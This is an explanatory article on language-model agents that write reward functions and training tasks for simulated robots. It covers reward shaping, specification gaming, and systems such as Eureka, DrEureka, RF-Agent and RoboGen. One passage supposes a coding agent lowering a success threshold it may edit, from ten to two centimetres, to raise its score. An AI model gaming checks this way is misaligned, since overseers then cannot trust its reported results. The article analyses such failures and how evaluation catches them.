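# Teams of language-model coding agents that write training tasks and reward functions for robots

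## What a reward function is and how it goes wrong

In reinforcement learning, a robot, usually a simulated one, attempts a task many times. Code called a reward function scores it at each step, and a learning algorithm adjusts the robot's controller to increase the total score. For decades people wrote reward functions by hand. Since 2023 language models have written them too, and by 2026 teams of coding agents (language models that write, run and revise code in a loop with tools) were also writing much of the rest of the training setup, including the simulated scene, the routine that resets it after each attempt, the test for success and the training script. Reward functions often fail, whoever writes them, so judging the agents' work requires understanding how these failures happen.

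### Lifting a cube

An example task for a robot arm is to lift a cube ten centimetres off a table. Training produces a policy, the controller that maps what the robot observes (joint angles, the position of the cube, perhaps a camera image) to its next action. An episode is one attempt at the task, and a rollout is one run of the policy from a starting state to the end of the episode. Most training happens in a simulator, a program that computes the physics of the arm, cube and table, because a simulator can run thousands of arms at once and no hardware is damaged when an arm hits the table.

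Formally, such a problem is a Markov decision process, or MDP. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) gives it six parts: a set of states S, a set of actions A, a transition function T giving the probability of each next state, a distribution I of starting states, a reward function R and a discount factor γ between 0 and 1. For the cube, a state holds the pose and speed of the arm and the cube, an action is a command to the motors, and T is the physics. Robot tasks also need a rule for when an episode ends. If there is a time limit, the state has to include the elapsed time.

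The reward function outputs a number, rₜ, at each step t. The goal of training is to maximise the return, the sum r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + … over the episode. A γ below 1 makes later rewards count for less. The value of a policy π, written J(π), is its average return.

The success criterion is a separate test of whether a rollout completed the task, and training need not use it. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design*, a 2026 benchmark of methods that write and revise rewards, gives the example of a robot that must hold a cube at a target height for two seconds. The reward adds up separate terms for reaching, lifting and holding. The score is the share of attempts that end in a successful hold, so eight holds in ten attempts give 0.8. A robot can therefore earn a lot of reward for reaching and still score zero because it never completes a hold.

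### Why engineers add intermediate rewards

The most faithful reward for the cube is also the simplest. It is 1 when the cube reaches a height of ten centimetres and 0 at every other step. Learning from this reward is slow, because a learning algorithm improves a policy by comparing higher-scoring rollouts with lower-scoring ones, and an untrained arm moving at random almost never lifts the cube. If the arm succeeds on average once in 10,000 rollouts, about nine in ten batches of 1,000 rollouts will contain no success. Every rollout in those batches scores 0, so the algorithm has no differences in score to learn from.

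Intermediate rewards can make a large difference. In *When LLM Reward Design Fails*, Wang, Tang and colleagues (2026) trained agents in DoorKey-8×8, a small grid world where the agent must find a key, open a door and reach a goal. Agents rewarded only at the goal succeeded in 2.3% of episodes by the end of training, compared with 97.6% for agents given intermediate rewards that a language model had written and then revised.

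Reward shaping adds intermediate rewards so that a robot gets a learning signal before it finishes the task, but these rewards can discourage it from finishing. Suppose an episode ends on success or after 100 steps. To help a robot arm find a cube, an engineer gives it a reward of 1 for each step with its hand near the cube, and 50 for lifting it. Assume the hand reaches the cube on the first step and γ is 1. An arm that hovers beside the cube until time runs out receives 100. An arm that lifts the cube at step 40 receives only 90, made up of 40 for proximity and 50 for the lift, because lifting the cube ends the episode and forfeits 60 more steps of proximity reward.

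Each line of this reward looks reasonable by itself. Lifting the cube earns fifty times as much as being near it for one step. But training maximises the total reward, and the small reward for staying near the cube adds up to more than the single large one for lifting it. The highest-scoring behaviour is to hover for 99 steps and lift on the last one, for a total of 150, and a policy that never discovers the last-moment lift will just hover. Wang and colleagues note that repeated per-step bonuses can favour longer episodes or delayed endings in tasks that terminate. A bonus given only once avoids this accumulation, though it can still change which behaviour scores highest.

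Jette Randløv and Preben Alstrøm had a similar problem in 1998, as Klassen (2016) recounts in the lecture slides *Policy invariance under reward transformations*. They were training an agent to ride a bicycle to a goal, and they rewarded it for riding towards the goal but did not penalise it for riding away. The agent rode in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 metres around the starting point, because it earned reward whenever it was heading towards the goal and lost none when it was heading away.

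### Shaping that leaves the task unchanged

The bicycle suggests its own remedy, which is to charge for moving away exactly what one pays for moving closer. Lecture slides from Brown University (2024) put the condition this way for the undiscounted case: around any cycle of states, the added rewards must sum to zero. One way to guarantee it is to give every state s a number Φ(s), its potential, and to pay the difference on each move from s to the next state s′:

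F(s, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

*Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations* (Ng, Harada and Russell, 1999) proved that adding a reward F of the form above to an MDP's reward R leaves its set of optimal policies unchanged. The potential may depend on the state but not on the action, and γ must be the task's own discount factor. If γ is 1, there must also be an end state that the agent cannot leave and that gives no further reward, every policy must reach it with probability 1, and its potential must be zero. Any added reward without this form changes the optimal policies of at least one task.

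The proof uses Q\*(s, a), the best return available after taking action a in state s. Q\* satisfies a recursive equation called the Bellman equation. Subtracting Φ(s) from both sides and regrouping gives the Bellman equation of the shaped task, so the shaped Q\* is the old Q\* minus Φ(s). The amount subtracted is the same for every action in that state, so the best action doesn't change. Klassen adds that the same identity holds for any policy, so near-optimal policies stay near-optimal.

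For the cube, let Φ be 1 when the hand is near it, 0 when the hand is away, and 0 once the episode ends, whether by success or by timeout. With γ at 1, the arm receives 1 for arriving, 0 for staying, and −1 when the episode ends. Hovering now totals 0, and lifting the cube totals 50 regardless of when it happens. The table compares this with the per-step bonus and includes the same totals for γ = 0.99, a common setting.

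| Behaviour | Per-step bonus, γ = 1 | Per-step bonus, γ = 0.99 | Potential-based, γ = 1 | Potential-based, γ = 0.99 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hover for all 100 steps | 100 | 63.4 | 0 | 0 |
| Lift at step 40 | 90 | 66.9 | 50 | 33.8 |
| Lift at step 100 | 150 | 81.9 | 50 | 18.5 |

With the per-step bonus, changing only the discount factor makes the early lift score higher than pure hovering, but the late lift still scores higher than both. With the potential-based term, the totals are exactly the same as for a reward that gives 50 for the lift and nothing else, but the arm receives some reward as soon as it approaches the cube. A potential that rises smoothly as the hand gets closer would reward every centimetre of progress. The shaping itself doesn't favour an earlier lift. At γ = 1, a lift at step 100 is as good as one at step 40, and only discounting makes the earlier one better.

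The conditions are easy to break in code. Suppose the engineer sets the potential near the cube at 60 and subtracts it when the arm succeeds, but forgets to subtract it when time runs out. Hovering then earns 60 and lifting earns 50, so the arm again learns to hover instead of lift.

The theorem guarantees only that shaping preserves the optimal policies of the original reward, even if that reward is wrong. It does not guarantee fast learning, which depends on the choice of Φ. Klassen suggests choosing a Φ that approximates the best return available from each state, for instance by using the distance left to the goal. Most shaping in practice is not potential-based. Wang and colleagues describe the usual practice as adding heuristic bonuses for subgoals, and they note that the rewards their own language models wrote are not guaranteed to preserve the optimal policies either. For walking robots,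 Jeon, Heim and colleagues warn in *Benchmarking Potential Based Rewards for Learning Humanoid Locomotion* that naively written rewards can conflict with the desired behaviour and give erratic results unless someone tunes them well.

### Reward misspecification and specification gaming

A reward function is misspecified when it ranks behaviours differently from how its designers intended. Specification gaming, also called reward hacking, occurs when a policy scores well on the stated measure without doing the intended task. The per-step bonus is misspecified as soon as the engineer writes it, but no gaming occurs until the policy learns to hover during training.

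One of the best-known cases from before language models resembles the cube example. In *Data-efficient Deep Reinforcement Learning for Dexterous Manipulation* (2017), a simulated robot arm had to pick up a red Lego brick and stack it on another. According to a DeepMind post (2020) that draws on a collection of around 60 such cases, the reward depended on the height of the red brick's bottom face, and the agent raised that face by flipping the brick over instead of stacking it. A reply to the post's copy on the forum LessWrong, *Specification gaming*, corrects one detail. The agent got a fixed bonus for grasping the brick with its bottom face above 3 cm, not a reward that grew with height, and flipping the brick was the easiest way to pass that threshold.

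Skalse and colleagues cite another case, from 2017, in which a robot that was supposed to grasp an object tricked the learned model scoring it by positioning itself between the object and the camera.

Skalse and colleagues gave the first formal definition. Take two reward functions, with values J₁ and J₂, and a set of policies. The pair is hackable if the set contains two policies π and π′ with

J₁(π) < J₁(π′) and J₂(π) > J₂(π′),

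that is, if the two rewards disagree about which policy is better. (A tie under one of them does not count.) Their illustration is a robot that cleans three rooms, each worth 1 to its owner. If the reward pays for the attic and the bedroom and ignores the kitchen, the pair is unhackable. If it pays for the attic alone, the robot prefers cleaning the attic to cleaning both other rooms, and the owner does not. Leaving things out of a reward is sometimes harmless, and it is hard to tell by eye when.

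Their main theorem covers any set that includes all policies that may act at random, or even just all those within some margin of the best. In such a set, two rewards that each distinguish between policies can be unhackable only if they rank every policy identically, so no simplified reward is entirely safe. For a finite set of policies, however, non-trivial unhackable pairs always exist.

The result covers MDPs with finitely many states and actions, so it does not cover a robot arm with continuous joint angles. The definition is also symmetric, so a policy that does the task well but scores badly counts against the reward, even though training would seldom reach such a policy. Skalse and colleagues call their definition "arguably too strict" and note that a hackable reward is far from certain to be hacked. *Correlated Proxies* (2024) proposes a definition that starts from a base policy,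 such as typical human driving. The stated reward must correlate with the true one, and it is hackable if the policy that maximises it earns less true reward than the base policy. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) describes a definition of this form as less strict than the 2022 definition from Skalse and colleagues. It is probably also closer to what an engineer worries about, such as a trained policy that never lifts the cube when a crude hand-written controller lifts it three times in ten.

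Skalse and colleagues report a 2022 experiment in which Alexander Pan and co-workers deliberately built imperfect rewards for nine settings and saw reward hacking in five. Sometimes the true and stated rewards rose together for a while before the true reward suddenly collapsed. Good behaviour early in training is therefore weak evidence that it will continue with more training.

### How experts write rewards

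Human-written rewards may be a poor baseline for judging a language model's. The best evidence comes from *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design* (2023), in which Booth, Knox and colleagues gave 30 people an hour each with a toy problem. All had training or research experience in reinforcement learning, and most were graduate students. In the problem, an agent moves on a small grid with food in one corner and water in another. It should be hungry for as few of its 200 steps as possible, but it can eat only when it is not thirsty, and on each step it becomes thirsty with probability 0.1. The reward function is just four numbers, one for each combination of hungry or not and thirsty or not.

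The researchers then computed the best policy under each submitted reward and compared it with the best policy for the real task. Of the 30 rewards, 25 were right when food and water were in adjacent corners, but only 14 were right when they were in opposite corners. So 53% of the participants wrote a reward that failed to encode the task, even though they had only four numbers to choose.

The most common cause was the same one that makes the arm hover. Most participants (83%) chose their numbers by judging how good each state was, and only about 30% mentioned how rewards accumulate. One participant gave −1 for being hungry and thirsty, 0.3 for hungry only, −0.35 for thirsty only and 1 for neither. Each number looks defensible, but the optimal policy is to stand at the water and drink forever, because this keeps earning the 0.3 reward.

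The study also looked at the 22 participants who tried several rewards and ended with one that worked at least in the easy layout. Fifteen of them had earlier dropped a reward that did markedly better when the researchers retrained with a standard algorithm. One dropped a reward that reached a score of about 138,000 with one such algorithm and submitted one that reached about 1,000. Booth and colleagues call this overfitting, meaning that people tune a reward until it works with the algorithm and settings they are using. In a separate computation, they trained agents on 5,196 rewards for the same problem and ranked the results. The rankings at γ = 0.99 and γ = 0.8 were almost unrelated, with a correlation of 0.07, where 1 means the same order.

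This experiment covered only one grid world and one hour, and engineers who spend months on a single robot may well do better. But a robot's reward usually has far more than four numbers in it, and of 24 practitioners the same researchers surveyed, 92% had designed their latest reward by trial and error. The overfitting also affects comparisons between people and models. If a model's reward beats a human's under one algorithm, that may be partly because the human tuned theirs for a different one.

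### Gaming the reward and gaming the judge

When a language model writes the reward function, it adds a second layer of optimisation on top of policy training. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* defines the problem as finding the reward R that maximises the average of F(A(R)), where A is the training procedure that turns a reward into a policy and F is the score by which the designer judges that policy. Training adjusts the policy to increase R, while the agent that writes the reward tries to increase F by proposing rewards, training policies on them and keeping the rewards whose policies score best. Either R or F can increase without the robot doing what people wanted.

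Suppose the agent writes the per-step bonus and the policy games the reward by hovering. The agent sees that the success rate is zero and changes the next draft. An independent success criterion catches this kind of failure fairly well.

Now suppose the success criterion is that the cube must be above ten centimetres at some moment, and the policy learns to meet it by batting the cube into the air. An agent that keeps whichever reward function produces the most successes will end up keeping one that rewards batting. The policy then earns a high reward and a high success rate, so comparing the two doesn't reveal the problem. The fault is in the success criterion used to judge the agent's work, and someone has to watch the robot or check a different test to find it.

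The same benchmark paper reports failures of this type in its own experiments. On two tasks in HumanoidBench, a set of simulated humanoid problems, nine of 67 learned policies passed 75% of the reference reward for walking or crawling. Only two raters, both among the paper's writers, assessed the nine, and they judged all of them unnatural. The researchers also scripted two policies by hand, one that hops facing backwards and one that rocks in place, and these earned comparable reward, which is evidence that does not depend on the raters' judgment. In a simulated care task, a policy that scored well at scratching a patient's itch pressed on the arm at one point with more than 3 kilonewtons, enough to cause severe pain.

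More search makes this worse if the measure is flawed, because each extra candidate is another chance to find the flaw. Wider access also makes it worse. An agent that is allowed to edit the success criterion can raise its score by lowering the threshold from ten centimetres to two, and it may do so in good faith while fixing a test that never passes. The main protection is a held-out evaluation on conditions that neither the agents nor the training could see or adjust, but this works only if the evaluation's own test of success is sound.

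### What "without human-written reward code" leaves open

People can still do much of the work in automated reward design even when no person wrote the reward, a point that papers on the subject often stress. In the usual loop, the model starts from a task description and often the environment's source code, both of which people normally supply. The best-known example is Eureka, a 2023 system in which one model writes the reward code. The environment's own hand-written reward is left out of the prompt, but it may still be used to score the candidate rewards. One of the two new methods in *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* ranks its candidates by that reference reward, so a human-written reward still determines which one is chosen.

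The model also starts with a scene and a list of quantities the reward code may use. In the grid-world experiments of Wang and colleagues, software around the environment passes the reward function the agent's position, what it is carrying and a text description of events. Someone decided that these quantities mattered, and a one-time reward for picking up the key is much easier to write when a variable already shows whether the agent is carrying it. Hints in the prompt also help. In a control experiment, Wang and colleagues gave the model a fixed list of typical reward failures instead of a diagnosis of its own code, and that list alone recovered much of the improvement.

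Later systems automate more of this work. HARBOR, for example, has a team of agents working in stages to write the task and the training code along with the reward. This saves people work, but it also removes points at which a person would have noticed an error. In the benchmark study, some task descriptions were inaccurate, and a vision-language model was scoring video clips whose camera angles hid the outcome it was supposed to judge. People found the bad angles by watching the clips.

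## Eureka: one model writes the reward code

Most systems that write rewards with a language model either build on Eureka or are compared with it. In *Eureka* (Ma, Liang and colleagues, 2023), OpenAI's GPT-4 wrote a reward, trained on it, looked at the outcome and revised the reward, a process that Booth and colleagues had watched people do badly. GPT-4 wrote only the reward, while people supplied the simulated robot, the task and the test used to choose the best reward.

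### The search loop

GPT-4 receives a short task description, such as making a humanoid run as fast as possible, and the part of the environment's source code that computes the robot's observations. A script extracts this part, which gives GPT-4 the names of the variables it may use, such as the fingertip positions, and leaves out the hand-written reward. The prompt also requires the reward code to return each term of the reward separately, along with the total.

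One round of the search then goes like this:

1. GPT-4 writes 16 reward functions, each independently from the same prompt.
2. PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, trains one policy on each reward that runs.
3. A metric that people wrote scores each policy. For the humanoid it is forward speed. For nearly all the two-handed tasks it is 1 for success and 0 for failure.
4. The software keeps the reward whose policy scored best and lists how the metric and each reward term changed during training.
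5. GPT-4 receives that reward and its training record, and the next 16 candidates are revisions of it.

Each search lasts five rounds. Ma and colleagues ran five searches per task, so Eureka could try up to 400 rewards per task. Each search took less than a day on a machine with eight A100 GPUs, and they say four older V100 GPUs would be enough. To save context, GPT-4's prompt includes only the latest winning reward and its record, not earlier attempts.

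Writing 16 rewards at once guards against code that crashes. Suppose, for illustration, that each program has a 30% chance of running. The chance that at least one of 16 runs is then 1 − 0.7¹⁶, or about 99.7%. In every environment that Ma and colleagues tried, the first batch contained at least one working program. The calculation assumes independent attempts, which is reasonable because GPT-4 draws each program separately from the same prompt. But the success rate depends on the environment. If confusing environment code cut it to 5%, the chance of getting at least one working program would drop to 56%.

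Reward code that runs can still be a bad reward, and with current models this is a more common problem than code that fails to run. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* shows one round of Eureka with Claude Opus 5 on a button-pressing task. All eight candidates passed the code checks, but the policies trained on them had success rates from 0% to 89%.

Ma and colleagues found that revising reward functions worked better than sampling more first attempts. The best of 32 first attempts by GPT-4 did worse than the best from two rounds of 16, in which the second round revised the first.

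### Revising a reward from its training record

The training record, which Ma and colleagues call reward reflection, shows GPT-4 which reward terms the learning algorithm managed to increase. In one search on the humanoid, a term had stayed at zero throughout training, so GPT-4 removed it and added a term for keeping the torso high. In the next record, the new term stayed at around 3.3 while the speed term rose from about 1 to more than 200. GPT-4 rescaled both and subtracted a penalty for forceful actions, and the score rose from 3.79 to 4.37. When Ma and colleagues removed the per-term values from the record and left only the metric, the average score on the nine tasks they checked fell by 28.6%.

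But the record cannot show whether a term does what GPT-4 meant it to do. Another of the paper's examples, in which a simulated hand turns an object to a target orientation, contains what looks like a plain mistake. GPT-4 added what it described as a penalty for large angular velocities. The code subtracts

e^(−10(ω − 5))

whenever the object's angular speed ω is above 5, and nothing otherwise. This penalty shrinks as the object speeds up. It is close to 1 just above the threshold, 0.37 at a speed of 5.1 and less than 0.0001 at a speed of 6, so an object that spins fast costs the policy almost nothing. The score still rose, from 9.29 to 10.43, and by Eureka's rule a higher score is all that a reward needs to replace the previous one. Each of those scores came from a single training run, so some of the rise may be luck.

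### How it compared with expert rewards

The tests covered 29 simulated tasks and ten robot bodies. Nine tasks came from the simulator Isaac Gym and ranged from balancing a pole on a cart to running. The other 20 used a pair of simulated hands for tasks such as throwing an object from one hand to the other or unscrewing a bottle cap. Each test compared Eureka's reward with the one the task's designers had published.

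According to the paper's abstract, Eureka outperformed the expert rewards on 83% of the tasks. That figure appears to include ties. In the results section, Eureka beat or matched the expert rewards on all nine Isaac Gym tasks and 15 of the 20 two-handed tasks, which is 24 of 29, or 83%.

The other headline number is an average normalised improvement of 52%. It uses the score

(Eureka − Sparse) / |Human − Sparse|,

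where Sparse is the result of training directly on the task metric, with no intermediate rewards. A score of 0 means that Eureka's reward was no better than that, and 1 means that it equalled the expert's. Before averaging, Ma and colleagues limited each task's score to between 0 and 3, because a few were enormous. This keeps outliers from taking over, but it also means that a single task at the upper limit cancels out two complete failures.

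It is harder to say whether the comparison was fair, because it was biased in both directions. Earlier researchers had tuned the training settings to suit the human rewards, which put Eureka at a disadvantage. But Eureka chose its final reward from hundreds of candidates using the same metric that later graded it, and picking the best of many noisy scores inflates the winner's score. Ma and colleagues reduced that error by retraining with each final reward five times.

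Eureka's most striking demonstration, done only in simulation, was a five-fingered hand that spins a pen. The result depended on both Eureka's reward and a two-stage curriculum designed by the researchers. The hand first learned to turn the pen to random orientations, using a reward that Eureka had found. It then trained with the same reward on a fixed sequence of orientations that, when repeated, spins the pen. After both stages, the hand completed many turns in a row. It could not finish even one after the first stage alone, or when it trained on the spinning sequence from the start.

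### Rewards that look unlike human ones

To test whether GPT-4 had simply remembered published rewards, Ma and colleagues computed Eureka's reward and the human reward at each step of a training run and correlated the two. On the Isaac Gym tasks, most of the correlations were weak, and they were weaker on harder tasks. A few were negative even though Eureka's reward produced the better policy.

One such case is a task in which a robot arm opens a cabinet drawer. The correlation was −0.30 and the normalised score was 11.98. The reward has two terms for getting hold of the handle, each worth at most 1, and a third equal to e^(20d), where d is how far the drawer is open. The metric counts success when d reaches 0.39, at which point the third term is worth about 2,400. Ma and colleagues suggest that negative correlations show Eureka discovering design principles that run counter to human intuition.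 In this case the principle seems to be the fairly blunt one of giving a huge reward for the quantity that the metric tests.

A low correlation also does not mean that two rewards encourage different behaviour, since potential-based shaping can change every reward value and leave the best policy the same. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* compares rewards using EPIC distance, which removes the effect of such shaping and is 0 when two rewards lead to the same optimal policies. On ten tasks from Meta-World, a set of simulated arm tasks, Eureka's best rewards were about 0.2 from the hand-written reference, while random rewards were 0.65 away. The tasks and the model differ from those of 2023, so this does not overturn the earlier result, but it suggests that a model's reward can look very different from a hand-written one and still encourage much the same behaviour.

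In the same measurements, the rewards on those ten tasks did not get closer to the human-written reference over five rounds of revision, even though the search found better policies. The study tracked four methods on each task, and of the 40 task-method pairs, the distance fell significantly in one and rose in ten. Being closer to the reference also did not predict a better score.

### What people still supplied

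Eureka automated one file, the reward code, which GPT-4 wrote. The robot model, scene, resets, observations and training algorithm already existed, as did the metric used to choose the best reward function. Ma and colleagues' formal definition of the problem treats this metric as a given that the designer can query. Apart from a task description of a sentence or a paragraph, the metric is the only part of the loop that represents what people want.

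The task description could be wrong. For the two-handed tasks, Ma and colleagues used the benchmark's official text. The text for DoorOpenInward says that an open door has to be closed, but the metric counts a success when the door handles are more than 0.5 apart, which fits the task's name. A search can recover from this sort of error, because rewards for closing the door would score badly and GPT-4 would get the zeros as feedback. It can't recover in this way if the metric is wrong.

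A metric can also be correct but incomplete, as forward speed is for the humanoid, because it doesn't measure how the robot runs. Ma and colleagues replaced the automatic record with a person's comments in ordinary language, with one reward per round. They then showed 20 students videos of the resulting gait and the gait from Eureka's best automatic reward. A large majority preferred the gait shaped by the comments, although it was slightly slower. A single number is generally coarse feedback, so the later Reward Design Agent judges video.

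Eureka also did better when its search started from a human-written reward instead of GPT-4's first attempt. The researchers tried this on several two-handed tasks, and on each one the result beat both the human reward and ordinary Eureka. For pouring from a kettle, one round of revision raised the success rate from 11% to 91%. Ma and colleagues suggest that people know which variables matter but are less good at combining them into a reward, which fits what Booth and colleagues saw in their grid world.

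### Two systems that kept people in other places

*Language to Rewards for Robotic Skill Synthesis* (2023) describes an earlier, more constrained system of the same kind, in which the language model does not write free-form code. According to *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design*, the model first rewrites a user's instruction by filling in a template for the desired motion, then turns the result into code that sets the weights of prewritten reward terms. The system doesn't train a policy, because a planner computes the robot's movements from that reward on the spot, and a person types corrections.

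This makes the output safer to run but limits what it can express. Ma and colleagues adapted the method to their own tasks, building its fixed terms from parts of the human rewards where they could. The adapted method performed about as well as Eureka on simple tasks such as balancing a pole, but much worse on tasks involving hands. Training with its reward for pouring from the kettle, a sum of six distances between hands, kettle and bucket, produced a 7% success rate.

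*Text2Reward* (Xie, Zhao and colleagues, 2023) uses GPT-4 to write free-form reward code but relies on a person to judge the results. Experts first write a compact description of the environment as Python classes, which is used in place of the raw source code. If the reward code crashes, Text2Reward returns the error message to GPT-4 until the code runs, whereas Eureka relies on generating a large batch. This cut the error rate from 10% to near zero. After training, a user watches videos of the robot and says what is wrong.

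Without human feedback, Text2Reward's reward functions matched or beat expert-written ones on 13 of 17 robot-arm tasks. Feedback helped when the instruction was vague. When asked to make a four-legged robot lie down, the system produced a policy that made it lie the wrong way up, and one sentence of feedback fixed this. Two rounds of feedback raised one version's success rate at stacking one cube on another from zero to nearly 100%. Xie and colleagues gave the feedback themselves in these trials, seeing only the videos and learning curves, so it is less certain how well a newcomer's feedback would work.

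### DrEureka: from simulation to a real robot

A reward function that works in simulation can fail on a real robot, because the simulator's friction, masses and motors never exactly match the real ones. Engineers often deal with this through domain randomization, which varies such physical parameters during training so that the policy learns to tolerate the differences. *DrEureka* (Ma, Liang and colleagues, 2024) also has the language model choose which parameters to vary and by how much.

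DrEureka first runs Eureka's reward search with one addition, a safety instruction in the prompt that covers stability, smoothness and other desirable traits of the task. The search optimises a score in simulation, where nothing breaks. A simulated robot can often score higher by overdriving its motors or moving unnaturally, so the search tends to favour rewards that leave out safety terms. An engineer could add a penalty on motor force afterwards, but would have to design it by hand, and if it outweighed the other terms, the robot might learn to barely move. With the instruction in the prompt, the model can balance safety against the task while it writes the whole reward.

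Next, DrEureka tests which physical conditions the resulting policy can handle. It changes one physical parameter at a time, leaves the others at their defaults, and runs the policy without retraining. A value counts as feasible if the policy still meets a preset success criterion, and the lowest and highest feasible values become the parameter's limits. This takes little compute, but testing parameters one at a time cannot reveal bad combinations, such as a slippery floor together with a heavy load.

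The model is then given these limits, chooses which parameters to randomize and sets narrower ranges within them. It writes several such configurations, and a separate policy is trained under each. The policies are hard to rank in simulation because each trained under different physics, so Ma and colleagues tested them all on the real robot and reported the best and average results.

On a small four-legged robot, the Unitree Go1, the policies walked 34% faster and 20% farther than those trained with a human-designed reward and randomization. For a robot hand that turns a cube, the best policy made nearly 300% more rotations in a fixed time than the human-designed one, but the team had chosen that policy from several by testing them on the real robot. The team also trained the Go1 to balance and walk on a yoga ball, a task with no earlier human configuration for comparison. It stayed on for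 minutes at a time, indoors and outdoors. In all three tasks, people still supplied the simulator, the task metric, the safety instruction and the values to test for each parameter.

### RF-Agent's tree search

Eureka throws away everything except its latest winner. If that reward is a dead end, all 16 revisions start from the dead end. Gao, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *RF-Agent*, keep every reward in a tree instead, where each reward branches off from the one it revised. The method for exploring the tree is Monte Carlo tree search, best known from game-playing programs. At each branch, the search moves to the child with the highest value of

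(Q − Q_min) / (Q_max − Q_min) + λ [ √(2 log(N_parent + 1) / N_child) + v ]

Q reflects how well that reward and its descendants have scored, and N counts visits, so the square root is large for branches the search has rarely visited. The last term, v, comes from the language model's guess at how likely the reward is to produce an expert policy. This helps early on, when every real score may be close to zero. The weight λ shrinks over time, so the search explores less as it goes on.

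After picking a reward, the model revises it by changing its structure, adjusting only its weights, borrowing terms from high-scoring rewards elsewhere in the tree, reasoning over the chain of earlier versions, or deliberately writing something different.

Gao and colleagues tested RF-Agent on 17 tasks, seven from Isaac Gym and ten with two hands, and gave each method the same number of rewards to try. With both GPT-4o and the smaller GPT-4o-mini, RF-Agent came first or tied for first among the automated methods on all seven Isaac Gym tasks. Its average lead is less reliable than it looks because of the cabinet task, where the human reward scores only 0.11 and the sparse reward 0.04. Dividing by that small gap produces huge normalised scores. The right-hand column below leaves out that task and averages the published results for the other six.

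| Method and model | Average, seven tasks | Average without the cabinet |
|---|---|---|
| Eureka, GPT-4o-mini | 0.63 | 0.83 |
| RF-Agent, GPT-4o-mini | 1.70 | 1.25 |
| Eureka, GPT-4o | 2.00 | 1.19 |
| RF-Agent, GPT-4o | 2.68 | 1.34 |

Most of the gap between the methods disappears with the stronger model, but a clear gap remains with the weaker one, and Eureka falls short of the human rewards. Results on the two-handed tasks, where every method used GPT-4o-mini and could try 512 rewards, are similar. On three of these tasks where the human reward already worked well, including stacking blocks, Eureka reached less than half the success rate of the human reward, while RF-Agent matched or slightly exceeded it. A careful search seems to matter most when the model writing the rewards is weak. The process still takes a lot of compute, as Gao and colleagues acknowledge, because every reward needs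 its own training run.

### How much the search method matters now

*A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design*, from October 2026, compared six published methods, including Eureka and RF-Agent, with Claude Opus 5 writing the rewards. Five of the six trained 40 policies per search. REvolve, which keeps a population of rewards and generates new ones from them, performed best overall but fell behind on the humanoid tasks. None of the other five methods consistently beat the rest of that group. The 40-policy limit may have hurt RF-Agent, since Gao and colleagues allowed twice as many policies on their easier tasks and more than ten times as many on the harder ones.

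Extra rounds also made little difference on most of the Meta-World tasks tested. Limited to 16 candidate rewards per task, Eureka did about equally well on seven of ten tasks whether it wrote all 16 at once or revised a single reward 16 times. Writing them all at once did worst on the other three, which included inserting a peg and opening a drawer, so feedback still helps when the model cannot solve the task straight away. The researchers think later rounds help less because they mostly adjust the weights of existing reward terms.

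They then switched 30 design choices on and off across nine tasks. Only four clearly helped:

- keeping the policy from the point in training where it earned the most reward, instead of the final one
- giving the model a summary of the feedback
- scoring candidates by task success
- leaving four turns of history in the prompt

The list includes neither feedback on individual reward terms, the central part of Eureka's training record, nor the environment's source code. Leaving out the per-term feedback seems at odds with the 28.6% drop that Ma and colleagues measured when they removed those values. The most likely explanation is the difference in models, since Opus 5 may need less help than GPT-4 did in 2023, but the study did not vary the model and so cannot confirm this.

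Finally, the researchers combined a few simple choices into two new methods, after trying only 24 configurations on four tasks. These methods ranked first and second overall on the full set of 21 tasks, and also when the four development tasks were excluded. Some of their lead may come from extra training rather than better rewards, because both methods start each new policy from the best one found so far, whereas Eureka trains every policy from scratch. Starting from the best policy did not clearly help when the researchers tested it alone, but it might help in combination with the other choices.

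## RoboGen, Eurekaverse and RATs: models that propose the training tasks

In Eureka's reward search, people chose the task and the metric that scored each attempt, so GPT-4 could write a bad reward but could not make the task easier. Other systems also let a model decide what the robot should practise. This saves a lot of work, because every new task needs objects, a layout, starting positions and a reward. A hard skill may also need a series of easier versions leading up to it.

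A model that writes only the reward changes one part of the MDP, while a model that writes the task can also change the objects, the starting states and sometimes the test for success. This makes its results harder to interpret. Suppose a robot completes four of the first ten tasks a model proposes and eight of the next ten. The robot may have improved, or the second batch may have been easier, for example because the drawers it had to close started half shut. To tell which, researchers need to test the robot on a fixed set of tasks that the model did not choose.

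### RoboGen: from a microwave to a trained skill

Wang, Xian and colleagues (2023), in *RoboGen*, had GPT-4 set up nearly everything for a simulated robot, in six steps:

1. **Propose a task.** Software draws an object at random from a list of household items, such as a microwave. GPT-4 receives a description of its moving parts and suggests tasks. One is to heat some soup by putting the bowl inside, closing the door and setting the timer.
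2. **Build the scene.** GPT-4 names the other objects the scene needs, and software looks for them in Objaverse, a collection of more than 800,000 3D models. A vision-language model captions a picture of each candidate, and GPT-4 checks that the caption fits the task. GPT-4 also sets sizes, positions and starting states, so that a window the robot must close starts open.
3. **Split the task into subtasks**, such as gripping the microwave door and then pulling it.
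4. **Choose a method for each subtask.** Motion planning, which computes a path that avoids collisions, handles reaching and grasping. Reinforcement learning handles continuous contact, such as turning an oven knob. For dough and other soft materials, an optimiser adjusts a sequence of movements directly.
5. **Write the supervision.** For reinforcement learning, this is reward code. For soft materials, it is a target shape, and the score depends on how closely the material matches it.
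6. **Train.** The software takes the subtasks in order and runs each one eight times. The next subtask starts from whichever end state earned the most reward.

People supplied the object list, the prompts with their worked examples, the grasping and approaching routines, and the simulator. They also gave the arm a suction cup, which makes grasping much easier than with two fingers.

The generated object-handling tasks have 3.1 steps on average, and about half of those steps use motion planning. When the researchers allowed only reinforcement learning on 12 of the tasks, most of those tasks failed completely. The use of motion planning also means that much of RoboGen's output is recorded movement for one scene, not a policy that can react to changes. Even for walking and jumping, RoboGen searches for a sequence of joint angles.

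### How many of RoboGen's tasks were usable

Wang and colleagues inspected 155 generated object-handling tasks by hand and found faults in 19. The scene was wrong in 13 of these. For example, one task was to load paper into a printer, but the 3D model of the printer had no movable tray. The reward was wrong in the other six. They noticed no faults in the remaining 136 tasks (88%), but they may have missed some, since the experts in Booth and colleagues' study often overlooked faults in much simpler rewards.

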